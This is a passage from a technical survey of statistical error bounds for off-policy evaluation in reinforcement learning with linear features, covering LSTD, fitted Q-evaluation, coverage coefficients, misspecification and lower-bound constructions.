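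In one-step problems Â equals Σ̂, the feature covariance in the records, which does not depend on the outcomes. Once the recorded state-action pairs are fixed, so are the weights, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

|J(f̂) − J| ≤ √(φ₀ᵀΣ̂⁻¹φ₀ · log(2/δ) / (2n)).

The number of features does not appear in this bound. With 20 features, 10,000 records, δ = 0.05 and a coverage coefficient of 1, the bound is 0.014, the same as for one function chosen in advance. The log-determinant bound is larger in the same setting, 0.067, because it holds for every φ₀ simultaneously. An analyst who wants J for one patient population needs only one φ₀. The tighter bound requires that doctors did not choose later treatments in response to earlier outcomes. If they did, the weights would depend on the noise.

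For longer horizons, Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, prove a bound of the same kind for linear fitted Q-evaluation. They assume that F contains the rewards, the constant function, and the expected next value Pf of every f in F, which implies completeness. The data are independent H-step episodes with N transitions in total. Let mₕ be the target policy's mean feature vector at step h. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in J is at most

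√(log(12/δ) / (2N)) · Σ (H − h + 1) √(mₕᵀΣ⁻¹mₕ) + c p H^3.5 log(12pH/δ) / N,

where h runs from 0 to H and c depends on the coverage and conditioning of the features. The leading term involves one feature direction per step, and p enters only the second term.

The theorem also requires N to be at least of order pH³, up to logarithmic factors. The proof splits the error into a part linear in the error of the estimated transition matrix and a part with higher powers of that error. The linear part is a sum of mean-zero terms, which Freedman's inequality controls. The other part contains factors like (1 + ε)ʰ, where ε is of order √(pH/N). These factors stay bounded if ε is at most about 1/H, which requires on the order of pH³ transitions.

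A matching lower bound shows that the single direction is inherent to the problem. Duan and Wang change the transition probabilities slightly, by an amount linear in the features with coefficient vector x. The change cannot be reliably detected from the data if xᵀΣx is below about 1/N. It moves J by about m̄ᵀx, where m̄ = Σ (H − h)mₕ. Over all undetectable x, the largest change in J is about √(m̄ᵀΣ⁻¹m̄ / N), and no estimator can be accurate both before and after that change. The result holds near any problem in which the behaviour policy always has some minimum chance of moving to high-value states and to low-value states, provided N is large enough. The upper bound computes a coefficient for each step and then adds them up, so it can be larger than the lower bound. The two bounds take nearly the same form when the dynamics vary from step to step or when φᵀΣ⁻¹φ′ is never negative, as in tabular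 problems.

Their example shows how coverage depends on features rather than on visits. The target policy's features are (1, 0) in one of two states and (0, 1) in the other. The behaviour policy takes different actions, with features (z, 1 − z) and (1 − z, z). The target policy's actions never appear in the data, so the density ratio is infinite. But the coefficient for the direction (1, 0) is 1 + 1/(2z − 1)², which is 5 at z = 0.75 and 101 at z = 0.55. At z = 0.5 the two recorded feature vectors are equal, so the states cannot be told apart from the data.

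In the discounted version of the theorem, the estimator is LSTD (if there is no ridge penalty), and the leading term is

(1/(1 − γ)²) · √(mᵀΣ⁻¹m · log(12/δ) / (2N)).

This still assumes completeness.

### Coverage in the compressed dynamics

Amortila and colleagues drop that assumption and require only that Q is linear and that Σ and A are invertible. Replacing Â with A in the weights gives the function

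w_φ(s, a) = (1 − γ) φ₀ᵀA⁻¹φ(s, a).

It plays the role of a density ratio, since J = E_μ[w_φ r]/(1 − γ). Its second moment under the data is the new coverage coefficient,

C_φ = E_μ[w_φ²] = (1 − γ)² φ₀ᵀA⁻¹ΣA⁻ᵀφ₀,

which Amortila and colleagues call feature-dynamics coverage. For n above some threshold n₀, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|J(f̂) − J| ≲ (1/(1 − γ)²) · √(C_φ log(1/δ) / n) + terms that shrink faster than 1/√n.

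The name of the coefficient comes from a regression of the next features on the current ones. Let P_φ = E_μ[φ′φᵀ]Σ⁻¹, the p × p matrix that gives the best linear prediction of φ′ from φ. Starting from φ₀ and applying P_φ repeatedly produces a deterministic sequence of feature vectors, a compressed version of the Markov decision process. Its discounted average is

m_φ = (1 − γ)(φ₀ + γP_φφ₀ + γ²P_φ²φ₀ + …),

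and since A = Σ(I − γP_φᵀ), the coefficient becomes

C_φ = m_φᵀ Σ⁻¹ m_φ.

This is the mean-feature coefficient with m_φ in place of the true mean feature vector m.

The series converges if all eigenvalues of P_φ are smaller than 1/γ in absolute value. Fitted Q-evaluation converges from every starting point under the same condition. Even when the series diverges, the original formula for C_φ can give a finite value. In the two-state example, P_φ is 1.2. If the process starts in state 2, C_φ is 40 at γ = 0.8, infinite at γ = 5/6 and 2.5 at γ = 0.9. With the factor 1/(1 − γ)² included, the leading terms at 0.8 and 0.9 are equal, although fitted Q-evaluation converges at 0.8 and diverges at 0.9. At 0.9, the weights w_φ are −1 in state 1 and −2 in state 2, so they cannot be a true density ratio, which is never negative.

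### Tables, groups and complete classes

In a tabular problem, every state-action pair has its own indicator feature. Then Σ is diagonal with entries μ(s, a), P_φ contains the true transition probabilities under the target policy, and m_φ is the occupancy d. The coefficient is therefore

C_φ = Σ d(s, a)² / μ(s, a),

the second moment of the ordinary density ratio.

Grouping states can change the coefficient considerably. Consider three states with one action and γ = 0.9:

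- x always returns to itself with reward 0.5.
- y moves to z with reward 0.95.
- z always returns to itself with reward 0.45.

The Q-function is 5 at x, 5 at y and 4.5 at z, so a class that groups x with y still contains it. The process starts in x and stays there, and the data contain x and y equally often. The table compares the tabular coefficient with two coefficients for the grouped features, one computed from the true occupancy and one from the compressed dynamics.

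| Share of z in the data | Tabular | Grouped, true occupancy | Grouped, C_φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 67 |

Half of the recorded transitions from the group lead to z. The compressed dynamics therefore put 82% of the discounted occupancy on z, which the target policy never visits. LSTD uses its estimate for z to compute the group's value, and with few records of z, that estimate is noisy. Grouping reduces the parameters from three to two but makes coverage three times worse in the first row and 33 times worse in the second. Earlier work on state aggregation measured coverage in the grouped model, and Amortila and colleagues recover a version of its coefficient as a special case of C_φ.

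Bellman completeness removes the difference between m_φ and m. T maps the zero function to R, so R is linear in the features. Subtracting R from Tf shows that the expected next value of every linear function is linear too. In particular, the expected value of each next feature is linear in φ, so that E[φ′ | s, a] = P_φφ exactly. The true mean feature vector then satisfies

m = (1 − γ)φ₀ + γP_φm,

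and the solution of this equation is m_φ. Hence C_φ = mᵀΣ⁻¹m, and the leading term agrees with Duan and Wang's up to a constant. In the grouping example completeness fails, because x and y have the same value but different next groups.

Coverage is also good without completeness if the features include a constant, fitted Q-evaluation converges, and the average recorded features equal both the average next features and φ₀. P_φ then maps φ₀ to itself, and C_φ is at most 1. In a hospital, the last condition would mean that patients' average features are the same at the start, on a recorded day and on the following day. Earlier results for such near-stationary data compared whole distributions or covariances, whereas this one compares only means.

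### Why one bound contains the number of features

C_φ depends on unknown expectations, but an analyst can compute its empirical version Ĉ_φ by replacing A and Σ with Â and Σ̂. The corresponding bound holds at every sample size, with no lower-order terms:

|J(f̂) − J| ≲ (1/(1 − γ)²) · √(Ĉ_φ (p + log(1/δ)) / n),

where Ĉ_φ counts as infinite if Â is not invertible. For p = 20 and δ = 0.05, the extra p makes the bound about 2.8 times as wide as the leading term of the population bound, if the constants and coefficients are equal.

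The error is the inner product of a weight vector, Σ̂^(1/2)Â⁻ᵀφ₀, and a noise vector, ℓ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(b̂ − Âθ*). In any direction fixed beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the component of ℓ by a multiple of V√(log(1/δ)/n). But the direction of the weight vector is random and depends on the noise, because Â contains the recorded next states, which also determine the noise in ℓ. The proof therefore bounds ℓ in all directions at once, using a net on the unit sphere. A spacing of 1/2 is fine enough, so the net needs at most 5ᵖ points and the union bound adds a term proportional to p. When γ = 0, Â does not involve next states, so the weights no longer depend on the noise.

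For the population bound, the proof replaces the random direction with Σ^(1/2)A⁻ᵀφ₀, which does not depend on the data, so one application of Hoeffding's inequality gives the leading term. The remainder is the difference between the two directions, of order n^(−1/4), multiplied by the bound on ℓ in all directions, of order √(p/n). This product shrinks like n^(−3/4), so p affects only the lower-order part.

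The empirical bound covers all starting distributions at once, so it also controls the mean squared error of f̂ as an estimate of the whole function Q. Like the empirical bound, Duan and Wang's confidence interval can be computed from the data and contains a factor of √p. It allows treatments to depend on earlier outcomes.

The min-max analysis applies to the same estimator when F = G is linear, but the leading term of its error bound contains a log covering number, which is of order p. Amortila and colleagues leave open whether the min-max method can avoid the log covering number for non-linear classes. *Q-MMR* (Li and Jiang, 2026) avoids it for general classes with a different estimator.

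### Singular values and units of measurement

Many older bounds for LSTD contain the term 1/σ_min(A), where σ_min is the smallest singular value. This term measures how sensitive the solution of Aθ = b is to errors in A and b, but it also depends on the units of the features. If the only feature is blood pressure, switching from millimetres of mercury to kilopascals shrinks the feature by a factor of 7.5 and A by a factor of 56. C_φ and the estimate of J stay the same because the changes in φ₀, A and Σ cancel. The term also doesn't reflect where the process starts.

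Perdomo and colleagues remove the dependence on units by first rescaling the features so that their covariance is the identity. Let σ be the smallest singular value of

I − γΣ^(−1/2) E_μ[φφ′ᵀ] Σ^(−1/2).

For large enough n, they bound the average absolute error of f̂ under the data distribution by a multiple of

(1/σ²) · √(p log(1/δ) / n),

apart from other features of the regression problem. Errors in the estimated rewards enter their detailed bound with a factor 1/σ, and errors in the estimated transitions with 1/σ². The second factor of 1/σ bounds the size of Q. Amortila and colleagues use the known range of Q instead.

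The two coverage measures satisfy

√C_φ ≤ (1 − γ) √(φ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹φ₀) / σ,

and the right side can be larger by any factor. In an example based on theirs, there are two uncorrelated features with unit second moment, and the rescaled matrix is diagonal with entries 0.01 and 1. If the process starts with only the second feature active, the nearly singular direction has no effect on J. Then √C_φ = 1 − γ, but the right side is 100 times larger, which corresponds to 10,000 times as much data. For estimating the whole function Q, however, the first direction does matter, so Perdomo and colleagues' dependence on σ is not simply wasteful.

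Their other main result explains why A must be invertible. If it is singular, some other reward function gives a different linear Q but leaves A, b and Σ unchanged. In the two-state example at γ = 5/6, zero rewards give Q = (0, 0). Rewards of −2/3 in state 1 and 1/3 in state 2 give Q = (1, 2), and yet b = 0 in both cases. LSTD, fitted Q-evaluation and every other method that uses only these averages must fail on at least one of the two problems, even with unlimited data. An analyst who looked at the individual rewards would tell them apart immediately. (On harder linear problems, no estimator of any kind succeeds.)

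### What the lower-order terms hide

The leading terms can understate the error bounds at realistic sample sizes. Duan and Wang state explicit constants, so their second term can be calculated. With p = 20, H = 10, δ = 0.05 and every problem-dependent constant at its most favourable value, their theorem applies only from about 39 million transitions. At that point the leading term is 0.02, but the second term is 1.05, on a scale where J can be at most 11. The second term remains larger until N reaches about 140 billion. These are worst-case constants, and they do not show that the estimator itself needs so much data.

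For the analysis without completeness, the threshold n₀ is of order

((L² + σ_max(A)) / σ_min(A))² · log(p/δ),

where L is the largest length of a feature vector and σ_max the largest singular value. The smallest singular value of A, which is absent from the leading term, therefore returns here, and it appears in the remainder as well. In the example with diagonal entries 0.01 and 1, at γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, n₀ is about 430,000 before constants. There the requirement is an artefact of the proof, because no recorded transition mixes the two features and the noise in the first never reaches the second. When transitions do mix them, sampling errors in Â can carry that noise into the estimate of J.

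The empirical bound avoids the threshold, but Ĉ_φ can be very large when Â is close to singular. Amortila and colleagues also analyse a modified estimator, which minimises the norm of Σ̂^(−1/2)(Âθ − b̂) over a bounded set of parameters. Its bound contains C_φ and not σ_min(A), but its leading term also depends on the number of features and the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. *Fast and Robust Convergence Rate for TD(0) with Linear Function Approximation* (Kobeissi, 2026) proves that, when the data come from the target policy, temporal-difference learning with averaged iterates has a mean squared error of order 1/n with no dependence on that eigenvalue.

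## Least-squares temporal difference learning when the Q-function is not linear

If no linear function equals Q, LSTD still converges as the sample grows, to f̄ = φᵀθ̄ with θ̄ = A⁻¹b. This limit satisfies f̄ = ΠTf̄, where Π maps a function to the nearest linear one in the norm ‖·‖_μ. It generally differs from the best linear fit, ΠQ. The approximation factor of LSTD is the ratio of ‖f̄ − Q‖_μ to ‖ΠQ − Q‖_μ. Most of the literature on this factor deals with functions of the state alone, but the algebra is the same for state-action pairs. All examples below have one action per state.

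### Data from the target policy

Suppose first that μ is the stationary distribution of the target policy, so that if the current pair has distribution μ, the next pair does too. Averaging over the next step then cannot enlarge a function in root mean square: ‖Pf‖_μ ≤ ‖f‖_μ for every f. Mou, Pananjady and Wainwright (2020), in *Optimal oracle inequalities for solving projected fixed-point equations*, give a short proof of the classical bound, which is due to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. Since Q = TQ,

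f̄ − ΠQ = ΠTf̄ − ΠTQ = γΠP(f̄ − Q).

Projection cannot enlarge a function either, so ‖f̄ − ΠQ‖_μ ≤ γ‖f̄ − Q‖_μ. The difference ΠQ − Q is uncorrelated with every linear function, including f̄ − ΠQ, so by Pythagoras' theorem

‖f̄ − Q‖²_μ = ‖f̄ − ΠQ‖²_μ + ‖ΠQ − Q‖²_μ ≤ γ²‖f̄ − Q‖²_μ + ‖ΠQ − Q‖²_μ.

Rearranging gives an approximation factor of at most 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 2.3 at γ = 0.9 and 7.1 at γ = 0.99.

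Many problems are better than this worst case. With one feature, let ρ = E_μ[φφ′]/E_μ[φ²] be the (uncentred) correlation between its present and next values. The sharper bound in Mou and colleagues then becomes

√(1 + γ²(1 − ρ²)/(1 − γρ)²).

(They state their factors for squared errors, so this is the square root of theirs.) At γ = 0.9 it takes the following values.

| Correlation ρ | Bound on the factor |
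|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.14 |
| 0 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 1 |

A slowly changing feature makes 1 − γρ small, so errors persist from step to step. But if the feature never changes along a trajectory, the part of Q that it cannot represent remains uncorrelated with it at the next step, so LSTD finds the best fit. For several features, the bound depends on γ and the p × p matrix Σ^(−1/2)E_μ[φφ′ᵀ]Σ^(−1/2), which an analyst can estimate from the records. An exact worst-case factor would also require knowing how the process acts on functions outside the linear class. Mou and colleagues point out that the number of samples needed to estimate this is on the order of the number of states.

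### A small change in the data distribution

The inequality ‖Pf‖_μ ≤ ‖f‖_μ can fail when the data come from another policy, and then the guarantee no longer holds. *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (Kolter, 2011) gives a two-state example. From either state, the process moves to state 1 or state 2 with probability 1/2 each, γ is 0.99, and the true values are 1 and 1.05. The only feature is 1 in state 1 and 1.051 in state 2, so the feature itself is within 0.001 of the true value in both states. The table shows how LSTD performs with unlimited data as the share of records from state 1 varies.

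| Share of state 1 | Estimated value of state 1 (true value 1) | Approximation factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.31 | 700 |
| 0.711 | 10.5 | 21,500 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 160 |

The first row is the stationary distribution. A passes through zero near a share of 0.711, so the estimate θ̄ = b/A can become arbitrarily large there.

The usual coverage coefficients give no warning. If the process starts in either state with equal probability, the occupancy is also half and half, so the maximum density ratio in the third row is only 1.7. Kolter draws the lesson that convergence is too weak a criterion for an off-policy algorithm, since an algorithm can converge reliably to a very bad answer. (Kolter's remedy is to reweight the records so that a weaker form of the inequality holds.)

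### An exact formula for the bias

Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári derive the difference between f̄ and the best fit exactly, for any data distribution. Write the best fit as ΠQ = φᵀθ° and let v = Q − ΠQ be the part of Q that the features miss. By the definition of the best fit, E_μ[φv] = 0. Now substitute Q = φᵀθ° + v into the Bellman equation Q − γPQ = R, multiply by φ and average over the data. With v′ for the value of v at the next pair, the result is

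Aθ° − γE_μ[φv′] = b.

Since Aθ̄ = b, subtracting gives

θ° − θ̄ = γA⁻¹E_μ[φv′].

LSTD therefore differs from the best fit only to the extent that the current features are correlated with v at the next step. If that correlation is zero, the factor is 1. Otherwise, A⁻¹ amplifies the correlation.

To turn this into a bound, let σ again be the smallest singular value of Σ^(−1/2)AΣ^(−1/2), and let ‖ΠP‖_μ be the largest ratio of ‖ΠPg‖_μ to ‖g‖_μ over all functions g. The formula implies ‖f̄ − ΠQ‖_μ ≤ (γ/σ)‖ΠP‖_μ‖v‖_μ, and by Pythagoras' theorem the approximation factor is at most

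√(1 + (γ‖ΠP‖_μ/σ)²).

The norm ‖ΠP‖_μ measures how much a function that is small on the recorded pairs can influence the fit through the next states. It is large when recorded transitions often lead to states that are rare in the data. The other quantity, σ, measures how close the moment equation is to having no unique solution. For data from the target policy, ‖ΠP‖_μ ≤ 1 and σ ≥ 1 − γ, which gives a factor of at most 9.1 at γ = 0.9. This bound is weaker than the classical 2.3.

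A variant of the two-state example from earlier sections shows the formula at work. The features are 1 and 2, both states move to state 2, and the data weight them equally. The true values are now 1 + e and 2, which requires a negative reward in state 1. The best fit has coefficient 1 + e/5 and a root-mean-square error of 0.63e. It misses Q by 0.8e in state 1 and −0.4e in state 2, so v′ is always −0.4e. Since A = (5 − 6γ)/2, the formula gives

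θ̄ = 1 + e/(5 − 6γ).

The factor is the same for every e other than zero. The table uses e = 0.1 for the estimates.

| γ | σ | Estimated value of state 2 (true value 2) | Approximation factor | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 3 | 12.0 | 26.9 |
| 0.83 | 0.004 | 12 | 124.5 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 1.5 | 6.8 | 15.1 |

The estimate is 12, although no policy can have a value above 5.9 when rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.83. The best linear fit would give 2.04. The upper bound exceeds the true factor by a little more than 2 because it allows for a function v concentrated on state 2, whereas the actual v is larger in state 1. Fitted Q-evaluation converges to the same poor estimates in the first two rows and diverges in the third.

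The same decomposition gives the bias in J. Let E₀[v] be the average of v over the starting states and the target policy's first action, and let w_φ be the weights that LSTD implicitly places on the data. Then

J(f̄) − J = −E₀[v] − (γ/(1 − γ)) E_μ[w_φ v′].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of the second term is at most (γ/(1 − γ)) √C_φ ‖Pv‖_μ. A large C_φ, which Amortila and colleagues call poor feature-dynamics coverage, can therefore increase the bias as well as the statistical error. If the process starts in state 2 and γ = 0.8, then C_φ is 40 and the two terms together are at most 10.5e, while the actual bias is 10e.

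### Whether another estimator could do better

LSTD uses only a few averages of the data, so a factor of 124.5 might be due to the method. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári ask what any estimator could achieve with unlimited data. The answer depends on the norm, on whether every state occurs in the data, and on whether the analyst sees the states or only their features. Seeing only the features is called aliasing, because different states can have the same features.

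| States in the data | What the analyst sees | Factor in root mean square | Factor in largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| possibly not all | states or only features | √(1 + (γ‖ΠP‖_μ/σ)²) | 1 + (1 + γ)/σ_min(A) |
| all | only features | √(1 + (γ‖ΠP‖_μ/σ)²) | 2/(1 − γ) |
| all | states | 1 | 1 |

The expressions with singular values are optimal up to a constant factor when they are large. They describe the worst case over problems that share the same values of these quantities, so a particular problem can be easier. In the two-state example, the feature value identifies the state and the data include both states, so an analyst could estimate each state's reward and next state, solve for Q exactly, and then take the best linear fit.

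Two problems show why hidden states are harmful. In both, state 1 moves to state 2, which returns to itself forever, and the only feature is the constant 1. In problem A, state 1 gives a reward of 1 and state 2 gives a reward of 0. In problem B, each state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. In both problems, 80% of the records come from state 1. An analyst who sees only the feature therefore finds a reward of 1 in 80% of records under either problem, so no amount of data can distinguish the problems.

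When γ = 0.9, the true value in problem B is 8 in both states, which a constant function represents exactly. An estimator with a finite factor on problem B must therefore return 8, as LSTD does. In problem A, however, the true values are 1 and 0. The best constant, 0.8, has a root-mean-square error of 0.4, while the constant 8 has an error of 7.2, which is 18 times as large. Since ‖ΠP‖_μ is √5 and σ is 0.1, the general upper bound for LSTD is 20.1. As the share of state 2 in the data shrinks, ‖ΠP‖_μ and the unavoidable factor both grow without limit.

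In the largest absolute value, the same pair forces a factor of 8/0.5 = 16, which rises to 20 as the share of state 1 approaches 100%. That limit is 2/(1 − γ), the entry in the second row of the table, and it does not depend on A at all. To achieve it, the analyst drops linearity and gives each distinct feature vector its own value, as if it were a state. Let G denote averaging over the records that share a feature vector. If some function of the features is within ε of Q everywhere, Q varies by at most 2ε among states that look alike, so GQ is within 2ε of Q. Averaging cannot increase the largest absolute value, and the solution h of h = GTh therefore satisfies

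‖h − Q‖ ≤ ‖GTh − GTQ‖ + ‖GQ − Q‖ ≤ γ‖h − Q‖ + 2ε,

which gives ‖h − Q‖ ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ). The price is a sample size that depends on the number of distinct feature vectors instead of p. Replacing h with the nearest linear function costs another constant factor.

Observing the states no longer solves the problem when some of them are missing from the data. Suppose all records come from state 1, where the reward is 0 and the next state is always state 2. The reward r in state 2 never appears. At γ = 0.9, the value of state 1 is 9r, so every number from 0 to 9 is consistent with the records. A single feature can represent the correct value of state 1, whatever it is, so the misspecification error under μ is zero. But ‖ΠP‖_μ is infinite, and every estimator is wrong by at least 4.5 for some r.

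With missing states, ‖ΠP‖_μ can be finite only if E_μ[φ(s)P(s′ | s)] = 0 for each missing state s′, which means that the features of the recorded states leading to s′ cancel. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári found a five-state example by random search, with three states recorded, in which every estimator still has an infinite factor. On each recorded state, the feature equals γ times its expected value at the next state, so A is zero and adding any multiple of the feature to Q changes only the rewards of the missing states. This is why A limits all the other algorithms too, although it comes from only one. If A is singular for this reason, the data do not determine which linear function is correct, and if it is nearly singular, a large change in Q can be indistinguishable from a small misspecification.

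The bound for the largest absolute value contains σ_min(A) but not ‖ΠP‖_μ, although this norm is the more demanding one. The reason is that the misspecification error in this norm already controls the missing states. Let q be the nearest linear function in this norm, with parameter θ_q, and let δ = Q − q. Repeating the derivation gives

θ̄ − θ_q = A⁻¹E_μ[φ(δ − γδ′)].

If feature vectors have length at most 1, the average on the right is at most (1 + γ) times the largest value of |δ|, and the bound follows. The bound can be loose. In the two-state example with γ = 0.8 and the features rescaled to 1/2 and 1, it gives a factor of 73, while the actual factor in this norm is 15.

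### Why a factor of 1 may need too much data

The last row of the table shows that misspecification adds no error beyond that of the best linear fit when the analyst can see the states and all of them are in the data. With unlimited data, the analyst learns the reward and transition probabilities of every state, computes Q without using the features, and projects it onto the linear class. For root mean square error, the data need not include every state, as long as recorded states lead only to recorded states. On-policy data satisfy this condition, so with unlimited data the analyst can do better than the classical 2.3.

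But learning every transition probability requires many visits to every state, which function approximation was meant to avoid. With only ten levels for each of the 17 variables in the steroid study, there would be 10¹⁷ possible states, but the records cover at most 21,490 patient-days.

Mou and colleagues prove that no estimator can guarantee a factor of 1 at such sample sizes, even with on-policy data and even if it may return a nonlinear function. When the number of states is at least of order n², the worst-case factor for any estimator is at least of order 1/√(1 − γ), the same order as the classical bound. The n² threshold comes from the birthday paradox. If the data spread evenly over D states, repeated states become common only once n is of order √D. With fewer records, almost every observed state appears only once, and the analyst learns nothing from its identity beyond what the features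 show. With 21,490 records and 10¹⁷ equally likely states, the probability of any repetition is about two in a billion.

Their general lower bound for linear fixed-point equations is sharper. For estimators that must return a linear function, it matches the upper bound for each value of the matrix of feature correlations, up to a factor arbitrarily close to 1. They also prove a weaker version when the number of states lies between n and n², and leave open the case where that number grows roughly in proportion to n. A factor close to 1 becomes achievable once n is much larger than the number of states, so the last row of the table is mainly relevant to small problems.

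### Misspecification as a source of noise

So far the statistical error has played no part. In ordinary regression an analyst can often treat it separately from the misspecification error, but in value estimation the two interact. Define

ξ = r + γf̄(s′, a′) − f̄(s, a), with a′ drawn from π.

The statistical error of LSTD is θ̂ − θ̄ = Â⁻¹ · (average of φᵢξᵢ). If Q is linear, f̄ equals Q, and ξ has mean zero at every state-action pair. Otherwise, the mean of ξ at (s, a) is the Bellman error (Tf̄ − f̄)(s, a), and φξ averages to zero only over the data distribution. The variance of the estimate then comes from both the random reward and next state after each pair and the random selection of pairs for the sample.

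The second source is easy to isolate in the two-state example because rewards and transitions are deterministic. If e = 0, LSTD returns the coefficient 1 from any sample in which Â is not zero, with no statistical error at all. If e is not zero and a share q of the sample comes from state 1, at γ = 0.8 the estimate is

θ̂ = 1 + qe/(0.8 − 1.4q).

With 10,000 independent records, q has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 0.005. For e = 0.1, the estimate varies around 1.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, entirely because of the misspecification. With 100 records, the standard deviation of q is 0.05, and q = 0.57 is enough to bring Â close to zero and make the estimate very large in magnitude.

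Mou and colleagues prove an oracle inequality, a bound that compares an estimator with the best member of the class, for on-policy temporal-difference learning on independent transitions. The estimate is the average of the second half of the iterates. For n large enough and any ω > 0,

E‖f̂ − Q‖²_μ ≤ (1 + ω) α² ‖ΠQ − Q‖²_μ + c(1 + 1/ω)(Vₙ + terms of order n^(−3/2)),

where α is their approximation factor and c a constant. The main statistical term is

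Vₙ = trace((I − M)⁻¹ S (I − M)⁻ᵀ) / n,

where M is γ times the matrix of feature correlations and S is the covariance of the noise from rewards and transitions. They evaluate S at f̄ instead of Q, so it includes the noise due to misspecification. A small ω keeps the multiplier of the misspecification error close to α² but enlarges the statistical term. A matching lower bound shows that no estimator of f̄ can improve on Vₙ by more than a constant factor in the worst case over a small neighbourhood of the problem.

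The extra noise matters more when the data form a single trajectory. The noise from random transitions has mean zero given the past, so its values at different steps are uncorrelated. The Bellman error is a fixed function of the state, and a slowly changing process can stay for a long time in a region where this error is positive. If the product of the Bellman error and a feature has correlation 0.9ᵗ between steps t apart, its average has about 19 times the variance it would have with independent records.

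Duan and Wainwright (2022), in *Policy evaluation from a single path*, analyse this case for kernel methods, which fit linear functions of possibly infinitely many features, using data from one path generated by the target policy. Their upper bound on the distance from the estimate to its large-sample limit contains two noise levels, one for the random transitions and one for the Bellman error combined with the dependence along the path. When Q belongs to the class, the second disappears and, beyond a certain sample size, a path is about as informative as the same number of independent transitions. Under misspecification, a path is less informative than independent transitions, and the gap grows as the process mixes more slowly.

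A minimax lower bound for certain kernel classes contains the same two terms, so the loss is not specific to LSTD. The first term comes from small changes in the transition probabilities that alter the value function, and the second comes from shifts in the stationary distribution. These shifts matter in the two-state example because changing the share of state 1 changes f̄ whenever e is not zero, and the analyst has to estimate that share from the data.

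Looking further ahead can reduce both effects. With a K-step look-ahead, the target is the sum of K discounted rewards and γᴷ times the fitted value K steps later. Repeating the on-policy proof with γᴷ in place of γ gives a factor of 1/√(1 − γ²ᴷ). At γ = 0.9 this is 2.3 for K = 1, 1.24 for K = 5 and 1.07 for K = 10. Duan and Wainwright find many settings where a longer look-ahead reduces this bias without increasing the statistical error, contrary to a common view. They simulated the same three values of K at γ = 0.9, with 5,000 repetitions for each sample size. With enough data, K made little difference to the statistical error when the class contained Q or the process mixed quickly. When the class was badly misspecified and the process mixed slowly, larger K reduced that error substantially.

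These results require trajectories from the target policy. With data from another policy, a K-step target for Q needs importance weights that are products of K − 1 ratios of action probabilities, which brings back part of the exponential variance of importance sampling.

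## Problems on which every estimator fails

If Q belongs to F, a condition called realizability, the misspecification error in the template bound is zero and only the statistical error remains. In ordinary regression, that error is small once n is well above log|F|. Jiang and Xie point out that realizability is often not enough in reinforcement learning, both for evaluating a fixed policy and for learning one. The evidence comes from problems constructed so that every estimator fails.

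Each construction uses two problems, or two families of problems, that produce nearly the same data but give the target policy different values. Let Δ be the gap between the values, and let t be the total variation distance between the two distributions of the dataset (0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap). Every estimator has an error of at least Δ/2, with probability at least (1 − t)/2, on at least one of the problems.

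### An error that grows at every level

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) gives a construction with H steps, no discount and rewards between −1 and 1. Each step has its own set of m ordinary states and one special state, where m = p/2 and p is the number of features.

- **Transitions.** Action 1 leads from every state to the special state of the next level. Action 2 leads from ordinary state c to ordinary state c of the next level, and from a special state to the next special state.
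- **Features.** In ordinary state c, action 1 has the unit vector e_c and action 2 has e_{m+c}. The special state has (e₁ + … + e_m)/√m for both actions.
- **Data.** The records at each level are uniform over the ordinary states and both actions. Special states never appear.
- **Rewards.** Ordinary states have reward 0 before the last level and a random reward of ±1 with mean r₀ at the last level. The special state has reward √m·r₀ at the last level and (√m − 1)·m^((H−h)/2)·r₀ at each earlier level h.

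The rewards make the Q-function of every policy linear in the features. In the special state, Q is always √m times its value for action 1 in an ordinary state. The feature covariance is I/p, whose smallest eigenvalue is as large as possible for features of length at most 1. In a one-step problem, least squares would be accurate under these conditions with a sample size proportional to p.

The process starts in the first special state. If r₀ = 0, every policy has value 0, and if r₀ = m^(−H/2), every policy has value 1. The data in the two cases differ only in the mean of the random reward at the last level. Distinguishing a mean of r₀ from 0 takes about 1/r₀² records, so every estimator needs a sample size of order (p/2)ᴴ.

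The next table shows the second problem for p = 8 and H = 10, where m = 4 and r₀ = 1/1024.

| Level | Reward in special state | Q in ordinary state, action 1 | Q in special state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/512 | 1/1024 | 1/512 |
| 9 | 1/512 | 1/512 | 1/256 |
| 8 | 1/256 | 1/256 | 1/128 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Linear fitted Q-evaluation works backwards from level 10. With N records per level, each fitted coordinate at level 10 has a standard error of √(8/N). The special state's value is half the sum of four coordinates with independent errors, so it has the same standard error. At level 9, action 1 leads from every ordinary state to this special state, so an error of e in its value shifts all four level-9 coordinates by e. These equal errors add up, putting the level-9 special state's value off by 4e/2 = 2e. The error doubles again at each earlier level. The final standard error is 1,448/√N,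 which is about 1.4 with a million records per level. The estimate is unbiased, but it cannot reliably distinguish a value of 0 from a value of 1.

Bellman completeness fails in this problem although F contains Q. If a candidate f is off by e in the special state at level 10, its image Tf is off by e in every state that leads there, including the special state at level 9. A linear function with those values in the ordinary states must be off by 2e in the special state, so Tf is linear only when f is exactly right in the next special state. The data contain no special states, so the inherent Bellman error measured under the data is zero and does not reveal the failure. The mean-feature coverage coefficient is only 8 at every level, but its guarantee requires completeness. The example has only 50 states, so the difficulty does not come from a large state space.

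Wang and colleagues also give an upper bound for linear fitted Q-evaluation that needs no completeness. Let C_h be the smallest number for which

E[(φ′ᵀθ)²] ≤ C_h · E[(φᵀθ)²] for all θ,

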